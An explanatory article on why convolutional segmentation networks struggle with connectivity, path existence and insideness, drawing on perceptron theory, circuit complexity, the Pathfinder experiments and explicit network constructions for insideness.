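# Why convolutional segmentation networks struggle with connectivity and path existence

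## Connectivity, pixel labels and convolution

Image segmentation assigns a label to every pixel in an image, such as road or not road, or blood vessel or background. Neural networks called segmentation networks now do much of this work. The common designs use convolution, an operation that computes the same weighted sum over a small window at every position in the image. Such a network can label nearly every pixel correctly and still be wrong about whether two regions are connected, whether a path runs between two points, or whether a point lies inside a closed curve.

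Suppose two black images, each 256 pixels on a side, contain a white line one pixel wide running from the left edge to the right. The line is unbroken in the first image, but in the second, one pixel in the middle of it is black. The images differ in only one of their 65,536 pixels, yet the two ends of the line are connected only in the first. A segmentation network that receives the first image and misses that pixel labels 99.998% of pixels correctly but cuts the line in two.

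The same thing happens with real images. Ventura, Pont-Tuset and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Deep Learning for Network Topology Extraction*, measured it on DRIVE, a set of 40 photographs of the retina in which experts have drawn the blood vessels. They thinned the output of a leading vessel segmentation network of the time to centrelines. Of the centreline pixels, 97.3% matched a vessel that the experts had drawn, but only 67.7% of the vessel segments (the stretches between neighbouring junctions) were unbroken. Some of that shortfall comes from the measure, since the experts' own drawings scored 92.6% after the same thinning. A more lenient threshold for counting a pixel as vessel raised the unbroken share to 78.3%, but also produced more false vessel pixels.

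*Topology-Preserving Deep Image Segmentation* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2019) shows that small pixel errors in microscope images of brain tissue can have the opposite effect, opening gaps in cell membranes so that many neurons merge into one. *TopoMortar* (Valverde, Koga and colleagues, 2025) notes that even state-of-the-art models still cannot guarantee that thin structures such as vessels and nerve fibres stay connected.

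In all these cases the network had to find vessels or membranes, and the breaks appeared in its output. Other experiments start from a clean black-and-white drawing and have the network predict connectivity itself. Much of the evidence comes from mazes and synthetic curves because poor contrast or blur can explain a failure on retinal photographs, but not on a clean drawing.

### Neighbours, components and holes

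Whether two pixels count as neighbours depends on the convention used. A pixel's 4-neighbours are those directly above, below, left and right of it, and its 8-neighbours also include the four diagonal ones. A path is a chain of same-valued pixels in which each is a neighbour of the one before. A connected component is a maximal set of same-valued pixels in which a path joins every pair. The path-existence problem is to decide whether two given pixels lie in the same component. A hole is a background component that the foreground cuts off from the outside of the image. The number of components is the Betti number β₀, and the number of holes is β₁.

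Insideness concerns a closed curve that never crosses or touches itself. On a continuous plane, the Jordan curve theorem guarantees that such a curve leaves exactly two regions, an inside and an outside. On a pixel grid, the guarantee fails if the curve and background follow the same neighbour rule. An example is a diamond of four white pixels around one black pixel. If both colours use 4-adjacency, the white pixels are separate components, but they still cut the centre off from the outside. If both use 8-adjacency, the white pixels form an unbroken loop, but the centre still connects to the outside through the diagonal gaps.

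Rosenfeld and Pfaltz described this paradox in 1966, according to the University of Auckland's *Algorithms for Picture Analysis* (2005). A year later, Duda, Hart and Munson proposed using one adjacency for the foreground and the other for the background, which makes the theorem hold again. *Jordan-Segmentable Masks* (De Benedictis, Altavilla and Del Buono, 2026) states the theorem for curves under 4-adjacency: a curve of at least eight pixels has β₀ = β₁ = 1 and divides the rest of the grid into exactly two 8-connected components.

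Both assignments are in use, and the choice can change a result. The pixels of a diagonal vessel one pixel wide touch only at their corners, so they form a single component under 8-adjacency but separate components under 4-adjacency. *Pitfalls of topology-aware image segmentation* (Berger, Lux and colleagues, 2024) lists inadequate connectivity choices among the flaws in how researchers evaluate topology-aware segmentation methods.

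These definitions also explain why some pixels can matter much more than others. *Continuous-tone Simple Points* (2026) uses the standard term "simple point" for a pixel whose value can flip without changing the image's topology. A pixel on the smooth edge of a thick blob is usually simple, but the missing pixel in a broken line is not, because filling it joins two components.

### Flood fill on a 5 by 5 grid

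Flood fill is a short algorithm that can determine path existence, holes and insideness. It marks a starting pixel, then at each step marks every unmarked pixel of the same value that neighbours a marked one. It stops when a step adds no new pixels. The marked pixels are then exactly the connected component containing the starting pixel.

In the grid below, `#` is foreground, `.` is background, and A and B are two foreground pixels. The question is whether a path joins them under 4-adjacency.

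```
A # # . B
. . # . #
# # # . #
# . . . #
# # # # #
```

The fill starts at A. Step 1 marks the pixel to its right, since the pixel below is background. Step 2 reaches the third column, where the way right is closed, so step 3 goes down. Step 4 goes down again, and steps 5 and 6 run left to the edge. Steps 7 and 8 descend to the bottom corner, steps 9 to 12 cross the bottom row, and steps 13 to 16 climb the right-hand column to B. Written into the grid, the step numbers look like this:

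```
0  1  2  .  16
.  .  3  .  15
6  5  4  .  14
7  .  .  .  13
8  9  10 11 12
```

B is marked, so a path from A to B exists. B is only four columns from A, but the fill took sixteen steps to reach it.

If we delete the pixel numbered 10, in the middle of the bottom row, the fill runs as before up to step 9 and then stops with ten pixels marked. B is not among them, so A and B are no longer connected, even though nothing in the neighbourhood of either has changed. A second fill from B marks the remaining six pixels. Marking every pixel took two fills, so there are two components.

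For insideness, the fill runs through the background instead, and the curve acts as a wall. In *Do Neural Networks for Segmentation Understand Insideness?*, Villalobos, Štih and colleagues (2021) repeat two operations: expand the outside region by one pixel, then erase any marks on the curve. The smallest possible case is a ring of eight pixels around the centre of an otherwise empty 5 by 5 grid. The sixteen border pixels start with marks. Expansion marks the ring, the second operation erases those marks, and the centre never receives a mark, so it is inside. If the ring is open at the middle of its top side, the mark reaches the centre in two steps. The same procedure finds holes, which are the background components left unmarked after a fill from the outside.

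### What a convolutional network computes

A convolutional layer takes one or more grids of numbers and produces new ones. For each position, it multiplies the numbers in a small window, often 3 by 3, by a set of weights called a kernel, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The weights are learned during training and are the same at every position.

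One step of flood fill fits into such a layer. Ringel and de Bem (2018), in *Critical Percolation as a Framework to Analyze the Training of Deep Networks*, wrote down weights that do it for mazes. Their layer receives the maze I, with 1 for an open cell and 0 for a wall, and the current grid of marks H, and computes

$$H_{\text{new}} = \sigma(K_{hot} * H + K * I + b)$$

where * is convolution and σ is the sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The kernel K_hot has the value λ at its centre and its four sides and zero in the corners, K is 5λ, b is −5.5λ, and λ is about 9.73. For an open cell with one marked neighbour, the sum is λ + 5λ − 5.5λ = 0.5λ, and the output is about 0.99: the cell gets a mark. For an open cell with no mark nearby the sum is −0.5λ and the output is close to 0. A wall cell gets nothing from the maze term, so even with marks on all four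 sides its sum is only 4λ − 5.5λ = −1.5λ, and it stays unmarked. Stack sixteen of these layers and they solve the 5 by 5 grid above.

The receptive field of a unit is the part of the input image that can affect it. After one 3 by 3 convolutional layer, the receptive field is a 3 by 3 window. Further layers widen it, but researchers disagree about whether they widen it enough for connectivity.

Most segmentation networks shrink the image to widen the receptive field, the area of the image that affects each output, faster. U-Net (Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox, 2015) is the best-known encoder-decoder, a network that compresses the image and then expands it again. The compressing half repeats two 3 by 3 convolutions followed by pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block and so halves the width and height. The resulting coarse grids summarise large areas but lose exact positions.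 The expanding half enlarges them step by step, and at each size it attaches a copy of the fine-grained grid from the compressing half so that later convolutions can combine wide context with precise location. A final 1 by 1 convolution turns the 64 numbers at each pixel into one score per class. Ronneberger and colleagues built U-Net for microscope images, and the survey *Image Segmentation Using Deep Learning* (2020) lists road extraction among its later uses.

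U-Net is a feedforward network, so the image passes once through a fixed number of layers (23 convolutional layers in the original). A recurrent network applies the same layer repeatedly to its own output, so it can run longer on a larger or more tangled image without new weights. Villalobos and colleagues let their recurrent networks run at test time until the labels stopped changing, the same stopping rule that flood fill uses. Before modern segmentation networks, *Beyond Feedforward Models Trained by Backpropagation* (2007) argued that deciding whether the top left and bottom right corners of an image are connected, with no diagonal moves, calls for recursion because following a shape is a sequential process.

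### Training and scoring

Training with pixel labels requires images in which people or a program have labeled every pixel with its correct class. At each pixel, the network's class scores are converted to probabilities. The loss is the sum over pixels of the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, and gradient descent reduces it by adjusting the network's parameters in small steps. Some designers weight the terms of this sum, as Ronneberger and colleagues did when they gave extra weight to the narrow strips of background between touching cells. Without such weighting, a pixel that breaks a line counts no more in the loss than any other.

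Each term in that sum concerns one pixel, but connectivity is a property of pairs of pixels, as Ventura and colleagues point out. Fixing one pixel as the start gives every other pixel its own label, which records whether it is in the same component as the start. Ventura and colleagues always placed the start at the centre of a small patch. Insideness doesn't require choosing a starting pixel, because the outside of the image serves as a common starting point for all pixels.

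Two scores are commonly used for these tasks, and they can differ widely. Per-pixel accuracy is the share of pixels with the correct label, and per-image accuracy is the share of images in which every pixel is correct. Suppose a network mislabels one pixel in a thousand, independently, in images of 42 by 42 pixels. Its per-pixel accuracy is 99.9%, but only about 17% of the images are entirely correct. If the same number of errors were concentrated in a few images, per-image accuracy would be above 99%. Villalobos and colleagues report both scores, and they compute per-pixel accuracy separately for inside and outside before averaging. Otherwise, a network that labelled every pixel "outside" would score very well on any image whose curve encloses a small area.

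Many experiments on connectivity use no pixel labels. An image classifier gives one answer for the whole image. The maze network of Ringel and de Bem, for example, classifies each maze as "solvable" or "unsolvable". Each maze therefore supplies one bit of training signal, whereas an insideness image supplies a label for every pixel off the curve. A classifier can also score well by using a rough correlate of the answer, without locating anything correctly in the image, so its success or failure is only indirect evidence about segmentation networks.

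With either kind of network, "can it do connectivity?" combines three questions that can have different answers in practice. The first is whether the network can represent the rule, meaning that some setting of its weights computes the right answer for every image of a given size. Memorising the images can't replace a rule here, since Villalobos and colleagues put the number of closed curves on a 32 by 32 grid above 10^47. The second is whether training finds such a setting. Two of their designs had the capacity to solve insideness but did poorly even on the curves they trained on. The third is whether the trained network works on new kinds of image. Other designs in the same study, including U-Net, scored close to 100% on new curves from the training family but failed on curves from a different family.

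A test set from the same generator as the training images cannot reveal that last kind of failure. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier to tell closed outlines from open ones. It reached 99.95% accuracy on images like those it had trained on, but its accuracy fell almost to chance when they changed the width or colour of the lines.

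## The case that local filters and fixed depth are the limit

Whether two pixels are connected can depend on a single pixel anywhere along the path between them, however long that path is. The oldest explanation of the failures is that feedforward convolutional networks use small windows and a fixed number of layers. On this view, once images are large enough, no setting of the weights gives the right answer for every image, so neither more data nor better training can help.

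### Minsky and Papert's theorem

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made connectedness the central example of *Perceptrons*, their 1969 book on an early kind of neural network. According to *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), the book's results on connectedness and parity (whether the number of white pixels is odd) were a main cause of scepticism about neural networks in the 1970s.

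A perceptron, as Minsky and Papert define it, has a layer of detectors, each of which outputs 1 or 0 depending on some of the pixels. An output unit multiplies these values by fixed weights, adds them up and compares the total with a threshold. Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, had already set out the main definitions and proofs. They defined the order of a property as the smallest number k for which some perceptron can compute the property using detectors that each depend on at most k pixels. A property has finite order if one value of k is enough for images of every size.

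Convexity has finite order, even though it is a property of the whole figure. Minsky and Papert gave every pair of pixels a detector that outputs 1 if both pixels belong to the figure and their midpoint does not. The figure is convex if the outputs add up to less than 1. Each detector depends on three pixels, so the order is at most 3.

Connectedness has no finite order. The proof uses striped drawings in which every odd-numbered row is full and the rows in between may contain any pixels at all. Such a drawing is connected exactly when every in-between row has at least one pixel. Here are two examples with seven rows:

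```
connected    disconnected
####         ####
####         ###.
####         ####
#...         ###.
####         ####
#...         ....
####         ####
```

The in-between rows hold 4, 1 and 1 pixels on the left, and 3, 3 and 0 on the right. Both drawings therefore have six pixels in these rows, with six pairs that share a row and nine that do not. Suppose a perceptron with two-pixel detectors could separate connected drawings of this kind from disconnected ones. Swapping two in-between rows, or shuffling the pixels within one, never changes whether the drawing is connected, so averaging the perceptron's weights over all such rearrangements would give another perceptron that works. But the averaged perceptron's output depends only on the three counts, which are the same for both drawings, so it would classify them the same way.

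The general proof extends this to m in-between rows and detectors of up to K pixels. After averaging, the weighted sum is a polynomial of degree at most K in the row counts x₁ to x_m. It must be positive when every count is at least 1, and zero or negative when any count is 0. Minsky and Papert then substituted

$$x_i = (t - (2i-1))^2$$

and let t run from 0 to 2m. Each odd value of t makes one of the counts zero, while no even value does, so the polynomial has to change sign 2m times. Its degree in t is at most 2K, which allows at most 2K sign changes. K is therefore at least m, and m can grow without limit as the image grows.

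The order of connectedness rises at least as fast as the square root of the number of pixels. Wang (2000) points out in *On Connectedness* that the theorem does not rule out a perceptron that detects connectedness at any fixed image size, because the perceptron could have one detector for each connected figure. But the number of connected figures grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so Wang reads the theorem as a statement about scaling.

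Minsky and Papert also proved a result about detectors confined to a small region, which is closer to convolution. Four drawings made of three long lines illustrate it:

```
A            B            C            D
#########    #########    #########    #########
#.......#    #........    ........#    .........
#########    #########    #########    #########
.........    ........#    #........    #.......#
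#########    #########    #########    #########
```

The lines in B and C are connected, but A and D each have one line that is disconnected from the rest. If the lines are long enough that no detector covers both ends, moving the left-hand link changes the weighted sum by the same amount wherever the right-hand link is. The sums for A and D therefore add up to the same total as the sums for B and C. If B and C are both above the threshold, A and D cannot both be below it. A single convolutional layer whose outputs feed one weighted sum is exactly this kind of machine.

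### What local counts can do

Although local counts cannot determine connectedness, they can compute something close to it. If the foreground uses 4-adjacency and the background 8-adjacency, then in every black-and-white image

$$\text{pixels} - \text{neighbour pairs} + \text{filled } 2\times2 \text{ blocks} = \text{components} - \text{holes}$$

where all the counts on the left concern the foreground. The result is called the Euler number, or β₀ − β₁.

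| Drawing | Pixels | Neighbour pairs | Filled blocks | Euler number | Components | Holes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixel | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ring of eight pixels | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ring plus a separate pixel | 9 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A single pixel and a ring with a separate pixel both give 1, although the first has one component and the second has two. All four drawings of long lines above also give 1. In A and D, a hole cancels out the extra component.

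Wang reports that Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that the Euler number is the only topological property of finite order. A convolutional layer can calculate it exactly for an image of any size, using one kernel for single pixels, two for horizontal and vertical pairs and one for 2 by 2 blocks, followed by a weighted sum over the image.

If an image has no holes, its Euler number is the number of components. Doroudi (2025), in *What Perceptrons Might Tell Us About Our Own Abilities*, points out a less familiar part of the theory, which is that perceptrons can detect connectedness when images are guaranteed to have no holes. Doroudi suggests that people should then be able to learn to solve flat mazes at a glance, and calls this implication counter-intuitive.

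If an experiment uses only drawings without loops, a network can tell one component from two by adding up local counts, without following any path. But the sum is a single number for the whole image, so it does not help a segmentation network decide which component a given pixel belongs to.

### How far information travels

The theorem about small detectors does not apply to deep networks, because they stack layers. Each 3 by 3 layer carries information one pixel further in each direction, so k layers give a receptive field 2k + 1 pixels wide. Carrying information from one side of a 256-pixel-wide image to the other takes 255 such layers.

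A network whose receptive field doesn't reach this distance must get some labels wrong. For example, if a straight line crosses the image and its left end is the starting pixel, a gap near the left edge disconnects the right end from the start. If that gap lies outside the right end's receptive field, the network gives the right end the same label with or without the gap.

Pooling enlarges the receptive field quickly. After one pooling step, neighbouring positions in the grid are two pixels apart in the image, and after two steps they are four apart. The compressing half of U-Net applies two 3 by 3 convolutions at each of five sizes, which gives receptive fields 5, 14, 32, 68 and 140 pixels wide. The same ten layers without pooling would have a receptive field 21 pixels wide. Dilation, which spaces out the weights of a kernel, enlarges the receptive field even faster. If the spacing doubles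 with each layer, from 1 to 64, seven 3 by 3 layers have a receptive field 255 pixels wide.

However, paths can be much longer than the image is wide. If white corridors fill every other row of an L by L image and join at alternate ends, the path through them is about L²/2 pixels long. In a 256 by 256 image, that is nearly 33,000 pixels. A network that runs flood fill, advancing one pixel per 3 by 3 layer, would need about that many layers to follow the path.

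A receptive field of 255 pixels covers the image, but this only guarantees that the relevant pixels can affect the output. To trace a path, the network must still compute from those pixels how the corridors connect, and it has only seven layers to do so.

Shrinking the image could in principle shorten the computation. To determine whether pixels outside a 16 by 16 block are connected, a network needs only a record of which of the block's 60 border pixels are connected to one another inside it. The records for four such blocks determine the record for the 32 by 32 block they form, so a few rounds of merging would cover the whole image. But each position in the smaller image would have to hold a record that gets longer as the blocks grow, and merging four records is itself a small connectivity problem. Ordinary max pooling keeps much less information. Applied to the raw image, it preserves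 whether a block contains a white pixel, but not which of the block's sides the white pixels connect.

Connectivity is difficult to compute because it requires many successive steps, although it needs little memory. Minsky and Papert described a serial procedure that scans the image pixel by pixel. Whenever the scan enters the figure across a boundary, the procedure follows that boundary. If it returns to its starting point without meeting a pixel that the scan has already passed, it has found a new component. It has to store only two positions at a time, which takes little more than 32 bits for an image of 65,536 pixels. Minsky and Papert concluded that connectivity has "an inherently serial character".

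Local connections are enough to detect connectedness if the network can keep running, which a fixed feedforward network can't do. Wang demonstrated this with a 30 by 30 grid of oscillators, units that switch back and forth between active and silent. Each one excites its four nearest neighbours, and a single shared unit inhibits them all. Oscillators on the same component fall into step with each other and out of step with those on other components, so the shared unit switches on once per component in each cycle. Within the first two cycles, a drawing of a cup produced one synchronised group and the written word "cup" produced three.

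### What circuit theory proves about depth

Minsky later made the much stronger claim, in an online comment, that a multilayer network without loops would need about as many layers as the image has pixels to test connectivity, but admitted to having no "decent proof". The claim is wrong for networks with long-range connections and enough units. Suppose a network keeps a table with an entry for every pair of pixels, and starts by marking the pairs that are neighbours. In each round, it also marks any two pixels that are both already paired with the same third pixel. This doubles the length of path that the table covers, so 16 rounds are enough for 65,536 pixels. Each round takes two layers of logic gates, so the network needs 32 layers in all, although its table has more than four billion entries.

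Circuit complexity, the study of how many gates and layers a computation needs, makes this trade-off precise. Its results concern families of circuits, with one circuit for each number of pixels n. A circuit's depth is its number of layers, and its size is its number of gates. A family has polynomial size if the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

| Circuit | Can it decide path existence in every image? |
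|---|---|
| AND, OR and NOT gates, constant depth, polynomial size | No |
| AND, OR and NOT gates, depth 2d, size about n^(n^(1/d)) | Yes |
| AND, OR and NOT gates, depth about 2 log₂ n, polynomial size | Yes |
| Threshold gates, constant depth, polynomial size | Unknown |

The impossibility result concerns AC⁰, which *Circuit Complexity of Bounded Planar Cutwidth Graph Matching* (2018) defines as the problems that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits can solve when their AND and OR gates take any number of inputs. As *Minsky the Theorist* (2016) recounts, complexity theorists proved strong lower bounds in the 1980s for constant-depth circuits that compute parity, and a circuit for connectedness would also give one for parity.

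A wiring trick that David Huffman suggested to Minsky and Papert turns parity into a path-finding problem. With two switches, two routes run from A to B. One is open only when switch 1 is on and switch 2 is off, and the other only when switch 1 is off and switch 2 is on, so a path exists exactly when an odd number of switches are on. Nesting this pattern handles n switches with about n² contacts, and the routes fit in a flat image without crossing. A small circuit of constant depth that could find paths in images could therefore also compute parity, which no such circuit can do.

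A constant-depth circuit can decide whether a path exists if its size is unlimited. *Dynamic Complexity of Expansion* (2020) gives a bound of depth 2d and size n^(n^(1/d)) for any graph with n points. One way to reach a bound of this form is to cut the path into n^(1/d) stretches, try every possible choice of the points where they meet, and check each stretch in the same way. *Constant-depth circuits vs. monotone circuits* (2023) uses a similar "guess-and-verify" argument for a wider class of problems. For 65,536 pixels, the formula gives about 2^4096 gates at depth 4 and about 2^64 at depth 16.

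Neural networks are more powerful than AC⁰ circuits, because a unit that compares a weighted sum with a threshold can compute more than an AND or OR gate can. Minsky and Papert gave a two-layer threshold network for parity, with one hidden unit for each possible count of white pixels. The proof that rules out AC⁰ circuits therefore doesn't apply to neural networks.

Nobody has shown that constant-depth threshold circuits of polynomial size fail at connectivity. *$\tilde{O}(n^{1/3})$-Space Algorithm for the Grid Graph Reachability Problem* (2018) cites Omer Reingold's result that path existence in undirected graphs characterises log space, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input size. If these circuits could decide whether paths exist in arbitrary graphs, they could therefore solve every problem in log space, which would be surprising.

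Images are a special case and may be easier. But Huffman's wiring still turns any formula of ANDs and ORs into a flat drawing, so a circuit for images would have to evaluate all such formulas. As of 7 October 2026, *OpenAI Math* (2026) lists a proof by OpenAI's models on randomness in log space, but none that separates log space from threshold circuits.

The theorems thus support a narrower claim than the one that opened this section. A network with a bounded receptive field fails on large enough images, and constant-depth circuits of AND and OR gates fail unless the number of gates grows very rapidly with image size. There is no such proof for a network whose receptive field covers the image. The scaling results also don't give the number of layers needed at a fixed image size such as 256 by 256, which has to be found by experiment.

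### The Pathfinder experiment

*Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units* (Linsley, Kim and colleagues, 2018) presents a test called Pathfinder. Each image is 150 by 150 pixels and contains two long, curving paths made of white dashes on black, and many shorter dashed paths as distractors. Two white circles mark either both ends of one long path or one end of each. The network classifies each image as a whole, according to whether a path connects the circles.

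The long paths have 6, 9 or 14 dashes, depending on the dataset, and the distractors have a third as many. Linsley and colleagues generated one million images for each length, using 900,000 for training and 100,000 for testing. They tried to prevent shortcuts by putting two long paths in both kinds of image, so that a loose end or a lone circle doesn't reveal which kind it is. The two paths also start close together, because otherwise the circles would tend to be farther apart when they were on different paths.

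Pathfinder is direct evidence about combining information over long distances, but only indirect evidence about connected components or path existence in the sense of flood fill. Its dashes never touch, so each one is a separate component, and a fill that started on one would never leave it. A network instead has to group dashes by how well they line up.

Most of the feedforward networks had one, three or five convolutional layers between the same input and output stages. Their kernels were 10, 15 or 20 pixels wide, and Linsley and colleagues adjusted the number of kernels to keep the parameter count equal. One-layer networks did best on the 6-dash paths but did no better than chance on the 9-dash and 14-dash paths. Three layers were enough for 9-dash paths, except with the smallest kernels, but helped little with 14-dash paths. Of the five-layer networks, only the one with the largest kernels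 came close to solving the 14-dash paths, and it learned slowly.

These results fit the view that depth and kernel size set the limit. Extending the networks' reach alone did not help. Neither dilated convolutions nor a "non-local" operation, which lets distant positions interact within a single layer, made a discernible difference to the pattern.

Linsley and colleagues then tried ResNets, very deep image classifiers in which shortcut connections carry each block's input past its layers. The 18- and 50-layer versions failed to solve the challenge, while the 152-layer version succeeded with nearly 1,000 times as many parameters as the recurrent network the researchers proposed.

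That network, the horizontal gated recurrent unit or hGRU, has just one recurrent layer. Its name comes from the horizontal connections between neurons in the same area of the visual cortex. At each time step, it updates two grids of numbers at every position:

$$H^{(1)} = \tanh\left(X - C^{(1)}(\alpha H^{(2)} + \mu)\right)$$

$$\tilde{H}^{(2)} = \tanh\left(\kappa H^{(1)} + \beta C^{(2)} + \omega H^{(1)} C^{(2)}\right)$$

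X is the output of a set of edge filters and stays the same at every step. C⁽¹⁾ and C⁽²⁾ gather activity from the surrounding positions through a shared 15 by 15 kernel, and the Greek letters are learned weights. Surrounding activity can suppress a position in the first equation and strengthen it in the second. A learned gate then sets how much of the result to blend into H⁽²⁾ before the next step. Each step applies the kernel twice, so information can travel up to 14 pixels at a time.

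With eight time steps, the hGRU solved all three datasets, with a negligible drop in accuracy as the paths grew. When Linsley and colleagues varied the number of steps, the network needed at least four for paths of 6 dashes, six for 9 and eight for 14. This increase is the study's best evidence for the serial view, because one would expect it if the network spreads activity along the path. People also take longer to judge whether two points lie on the same curve when the points are farther apart along it. Recurrent networks trained on mazes have since shown a similar link between running time and difficulty.

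The kind of interaction between neighbouring positions mattered as well as the number of steps. A standard gated recurrent unit with kernels of the same size and the same eight steps did worse than the hGRU. A version with two layers of processing did better on the 6-dash paths but could not solve the longer ones.

### The segmentation networks that succeeded

The results that fit this explanation least well come from three segmentation architectures in the same study. Linsley and colleagues tested a fully convolutional network (FCN), which combines enlarged grids from several depths; a version of U-Net; and SegNet, which uses the positions of the largest values in each pooling step to enlarge the image again. All three reached high accuracy at every path length, and U-Net learned nearly as efficiently as the hGRU. The FCN had about 200 times as many parameters as the hGRU, U-Net about 350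 times as many, and SegNet about 400 times as many.

None of the three networks is recurrent or especially deep. All of them used the compressing half of VGG16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers and a receptive field of 196 pixels, which is wider than the images. ResNet-50 has several times as many layers in that half but failed under the same training schedule, so depth cannot be the whole explanation. The expanding half of a segmentation network, which brings wide context back to precise positions, may have helped, but the experiment did not test its effect separately.

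Size didn't fully explain the results either. In supplementary tests, U-Nets with a half or a fifth of the parameters still solved the task, and only the version with a tenth had trouble at 14 dashes. ResNet-152 could no longer solve the 14-dash paths when Linsley and colleagues halved its parameters, even though it still had 152 layers. The U-Net with a fifth of its parameters still had more than ten times as many as the hGRU. The parameter counts support the claim that feedforward networks can solve this task but use parameters much less efficiently than the hGRU.

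However, Linsley and colleagues trained these three networks with one label per image, not with pixel labels, and reduced each network's output to a single decision by taking the largest value in the grid. The result shows that segmentation architectures can combine information along a dashed path, but not that they would label every pixel of that path correctly or handle paths from a different generator.

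In *Disentangling Neural Mechanisms for Perceptual Grouping*, Kim, Linsley and colleagues (2019) repeated Pathfinder with far fewer images, using 60,000 for each path length and holding out a tenth of them for evaluation. They added a second task in which two distorted letters overlap and the network must decide whether two markers lie on the same letter. Unlike Pathfinder curves, which have reliable local continuity but no characteristic overall shape, letters have familiar overall shapes and confusing local detail.

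Kim and colleagues built a recurrent network and disabled some of its connections. Horizontal connections link different positions within a layer, and top-down connections carry information from later layers back to earlier ones. With only horizontal connections, the network solved Pathfinder but struggled even with the easy letters. With only top-down connections, it solved the letters but did worse on Pathfinder as the paths got longer. The full network solved both tasks at every difficulty, and the version with neither kind of connection struggled on both. When they cut the horizontal version to a single time step, it could no longer solve Pathfinder.

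They also compared the networks' Pathfinder answers with those of 324 people, who had between 0.8 and 1.3 seconds to judge each image. The horizontal network accounted for 72% of the variation in human decisions that they considered explainable, compared with 43% for ResNet-152 and 23% for ResNet-50. This suggests that networks can reach the same answers on Pathfinder in different ways, and that the recurrent network's method is closer to the human one.

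Among the ordinary feedforward networks, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 solved every path length in the later study, although ResNet-50 had failed in 2018. U-Net had succeeded in 2018 but now struggled with the harder paths. ResNet-18 struggled too. Widening it to about as many parameters as ResNet-50 helped but still left it far behind, so depth did give ResNets an advantage that extra width could not replace.

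But depth can't explain why ResNet-50 failed in one study and succeeded in the other, because the path lengths and the number of layers were the same in both. The training differed. Kim and colleagues used fewer images, made up to 48 passes through them instead of four, tried four learning rates, and kept the best of 20 runs. ResNet-50's success means that some setting of its weights solves the task, but training in 2018 did not find one.

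## The case that networks can represent the answer but training does not find it

The Pathfinder studies did not show what solution ResNet-50 missed in 2018, and both used one label per image. Villalobos and colleagues tested more directly whether training can miss a solution that a network can represent. They used the insideness task, with a label for each pixel. First they specified weights that make two common kinds of segmentation network give the right answer for any closed curve. Then they trained networks of the same kinds and tested them on curves drawn by a different program from the one that drew the training curves.

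Each of their images contains a single closed curve, one pixel wide, that turns only at right angles and does not touch the edge of the image.

### Counting crossings along a ray

A straight ray from a pixel to the edge of the image switches between inside and outside each time it crosses the curve. The ray ends outside, so the pixel is inside if the number of crossings is odd and outside if it is even. On a pixel grid, however, a ray can also run along the curve for a while without crossing it. Take the pixel p in this drawing:

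```
. . . . . . . . .
. # # # . # # # .
. # . # . # . # .
. # p # # # . # .
. # . . . . . # .
. # # # # # # # .
. . . . . . . . .
```

A ray going right from p meets the curve twice, at the floor of the notch and at the right-hand wall, but it crosses to the outside only at the wall. Counting both meetings would wrongly classify p as outside.

Villalobos and colleagues avoid this by comparing the pixel's row with the row below. They count only the columns, from the pixel rightwards, in which both rows contain a curve pixel. A stretch of curve that crosses the ray adds an odd number to this count, and a stretch that turns back adds an even number. The floor of the notch adds 0 and the wall adds 1, so p gets a count of 1 and is inside. The counts for all the background pixels are:

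```
0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
4 # # # 2 # # # 0
4 # 3 # 2 # 1 # 0
2 # 1 # # # 1 # 0
2 # 1 1 1 1 1 # 0
0 # # # # # # # 0
0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
```

Every inside pixel has an odd count and every outside pixel, including the two in the notch, has an even one.

A feedforward network can do this in three stages. The first layer adds each pixel to the one below it, subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with 0, so its output is 1 where both pixels belong to the curve and 0 elsewhere.

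The next layers add up these values along the row. A single kernel as wide as the image could do it, but such kernels are rare in practice, so Villalobos and colleagues use a stack of dilated 3 by 3 kernels. Each kernel has a weight of 1 at its centre, a weight of 1 to the right and zeros elsewhere, and the spacing doubles from layer to layer. The third row of the drawing goes through these stages:

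```
first layer    0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0
spacing 1      1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 0
spacing 2      2 2 2 2 2 2 1 1 0
spacing 4      4 4 3 3 2 2 1 1 0
```

Each layer doubles the number of columns that a sum covers, so an image N pixels wide needs about log₂ N of these layers. (For a nine-column image the construction includes one more layer, with spacing 8, but here it would change nothing.)

The last two layers find out whether the sum s is odd or even. For each even number e, the network computes

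$$2\max(0, s-e+\tfrac12) - 4\max(0, s-e) + 2\max(0, s-e-\tfrac12)$$

For each even number e, the network computes a value that is 1 if the count of matching pixels, s, equals e and 0 if s is any other whole number. Adding these values for all the even numbers gives 1 for "outside" and 0 for "inside". Villalobos and colleagues took this parity step from a 2017 paper by Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah. It needs about 3N/2 hidden units at each position. For a 42 by 42 image, the whole network has nine layers: one to find the matching pixels, six to add them up and two for parity.

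The method uses nine layers, far fewer than flood fill would need on a winding curve, but it works only if the curve is closed. If we delete the middle pixel of the bottom wall in the drawing, p becomes connected to the outside, yet its count is still 1. The construction therefore proves that a modest feedforward network can represent insideness for a single closed curve, but it does not prove that one can represent path existence in arbitrary images.

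### Spreading "outside" from the border

The other construction is a form of flood fill that uses a convolutional LSTM. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network that stores information in a cell and uses learned gates to control what enters the cell, what stays and what comes out. In the convolutional version, every pixel has a cell, and the gates take input from a small window around that pixel.

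Villalobos and colleagues set the input gate so that the cell C always holds 1 at background pixels and 0 on the curve. The hidden state H starts at ½ on the border of the image and 0 elsewhere. Each step then computes

$$O_t = \sigma\left(2q\,(\mathbf{1}_{3\times3} * H_{t-1}) - \tfrac{q}{2}\right), \qquad H_t = O_t \cdot \tanh(C_t)$$

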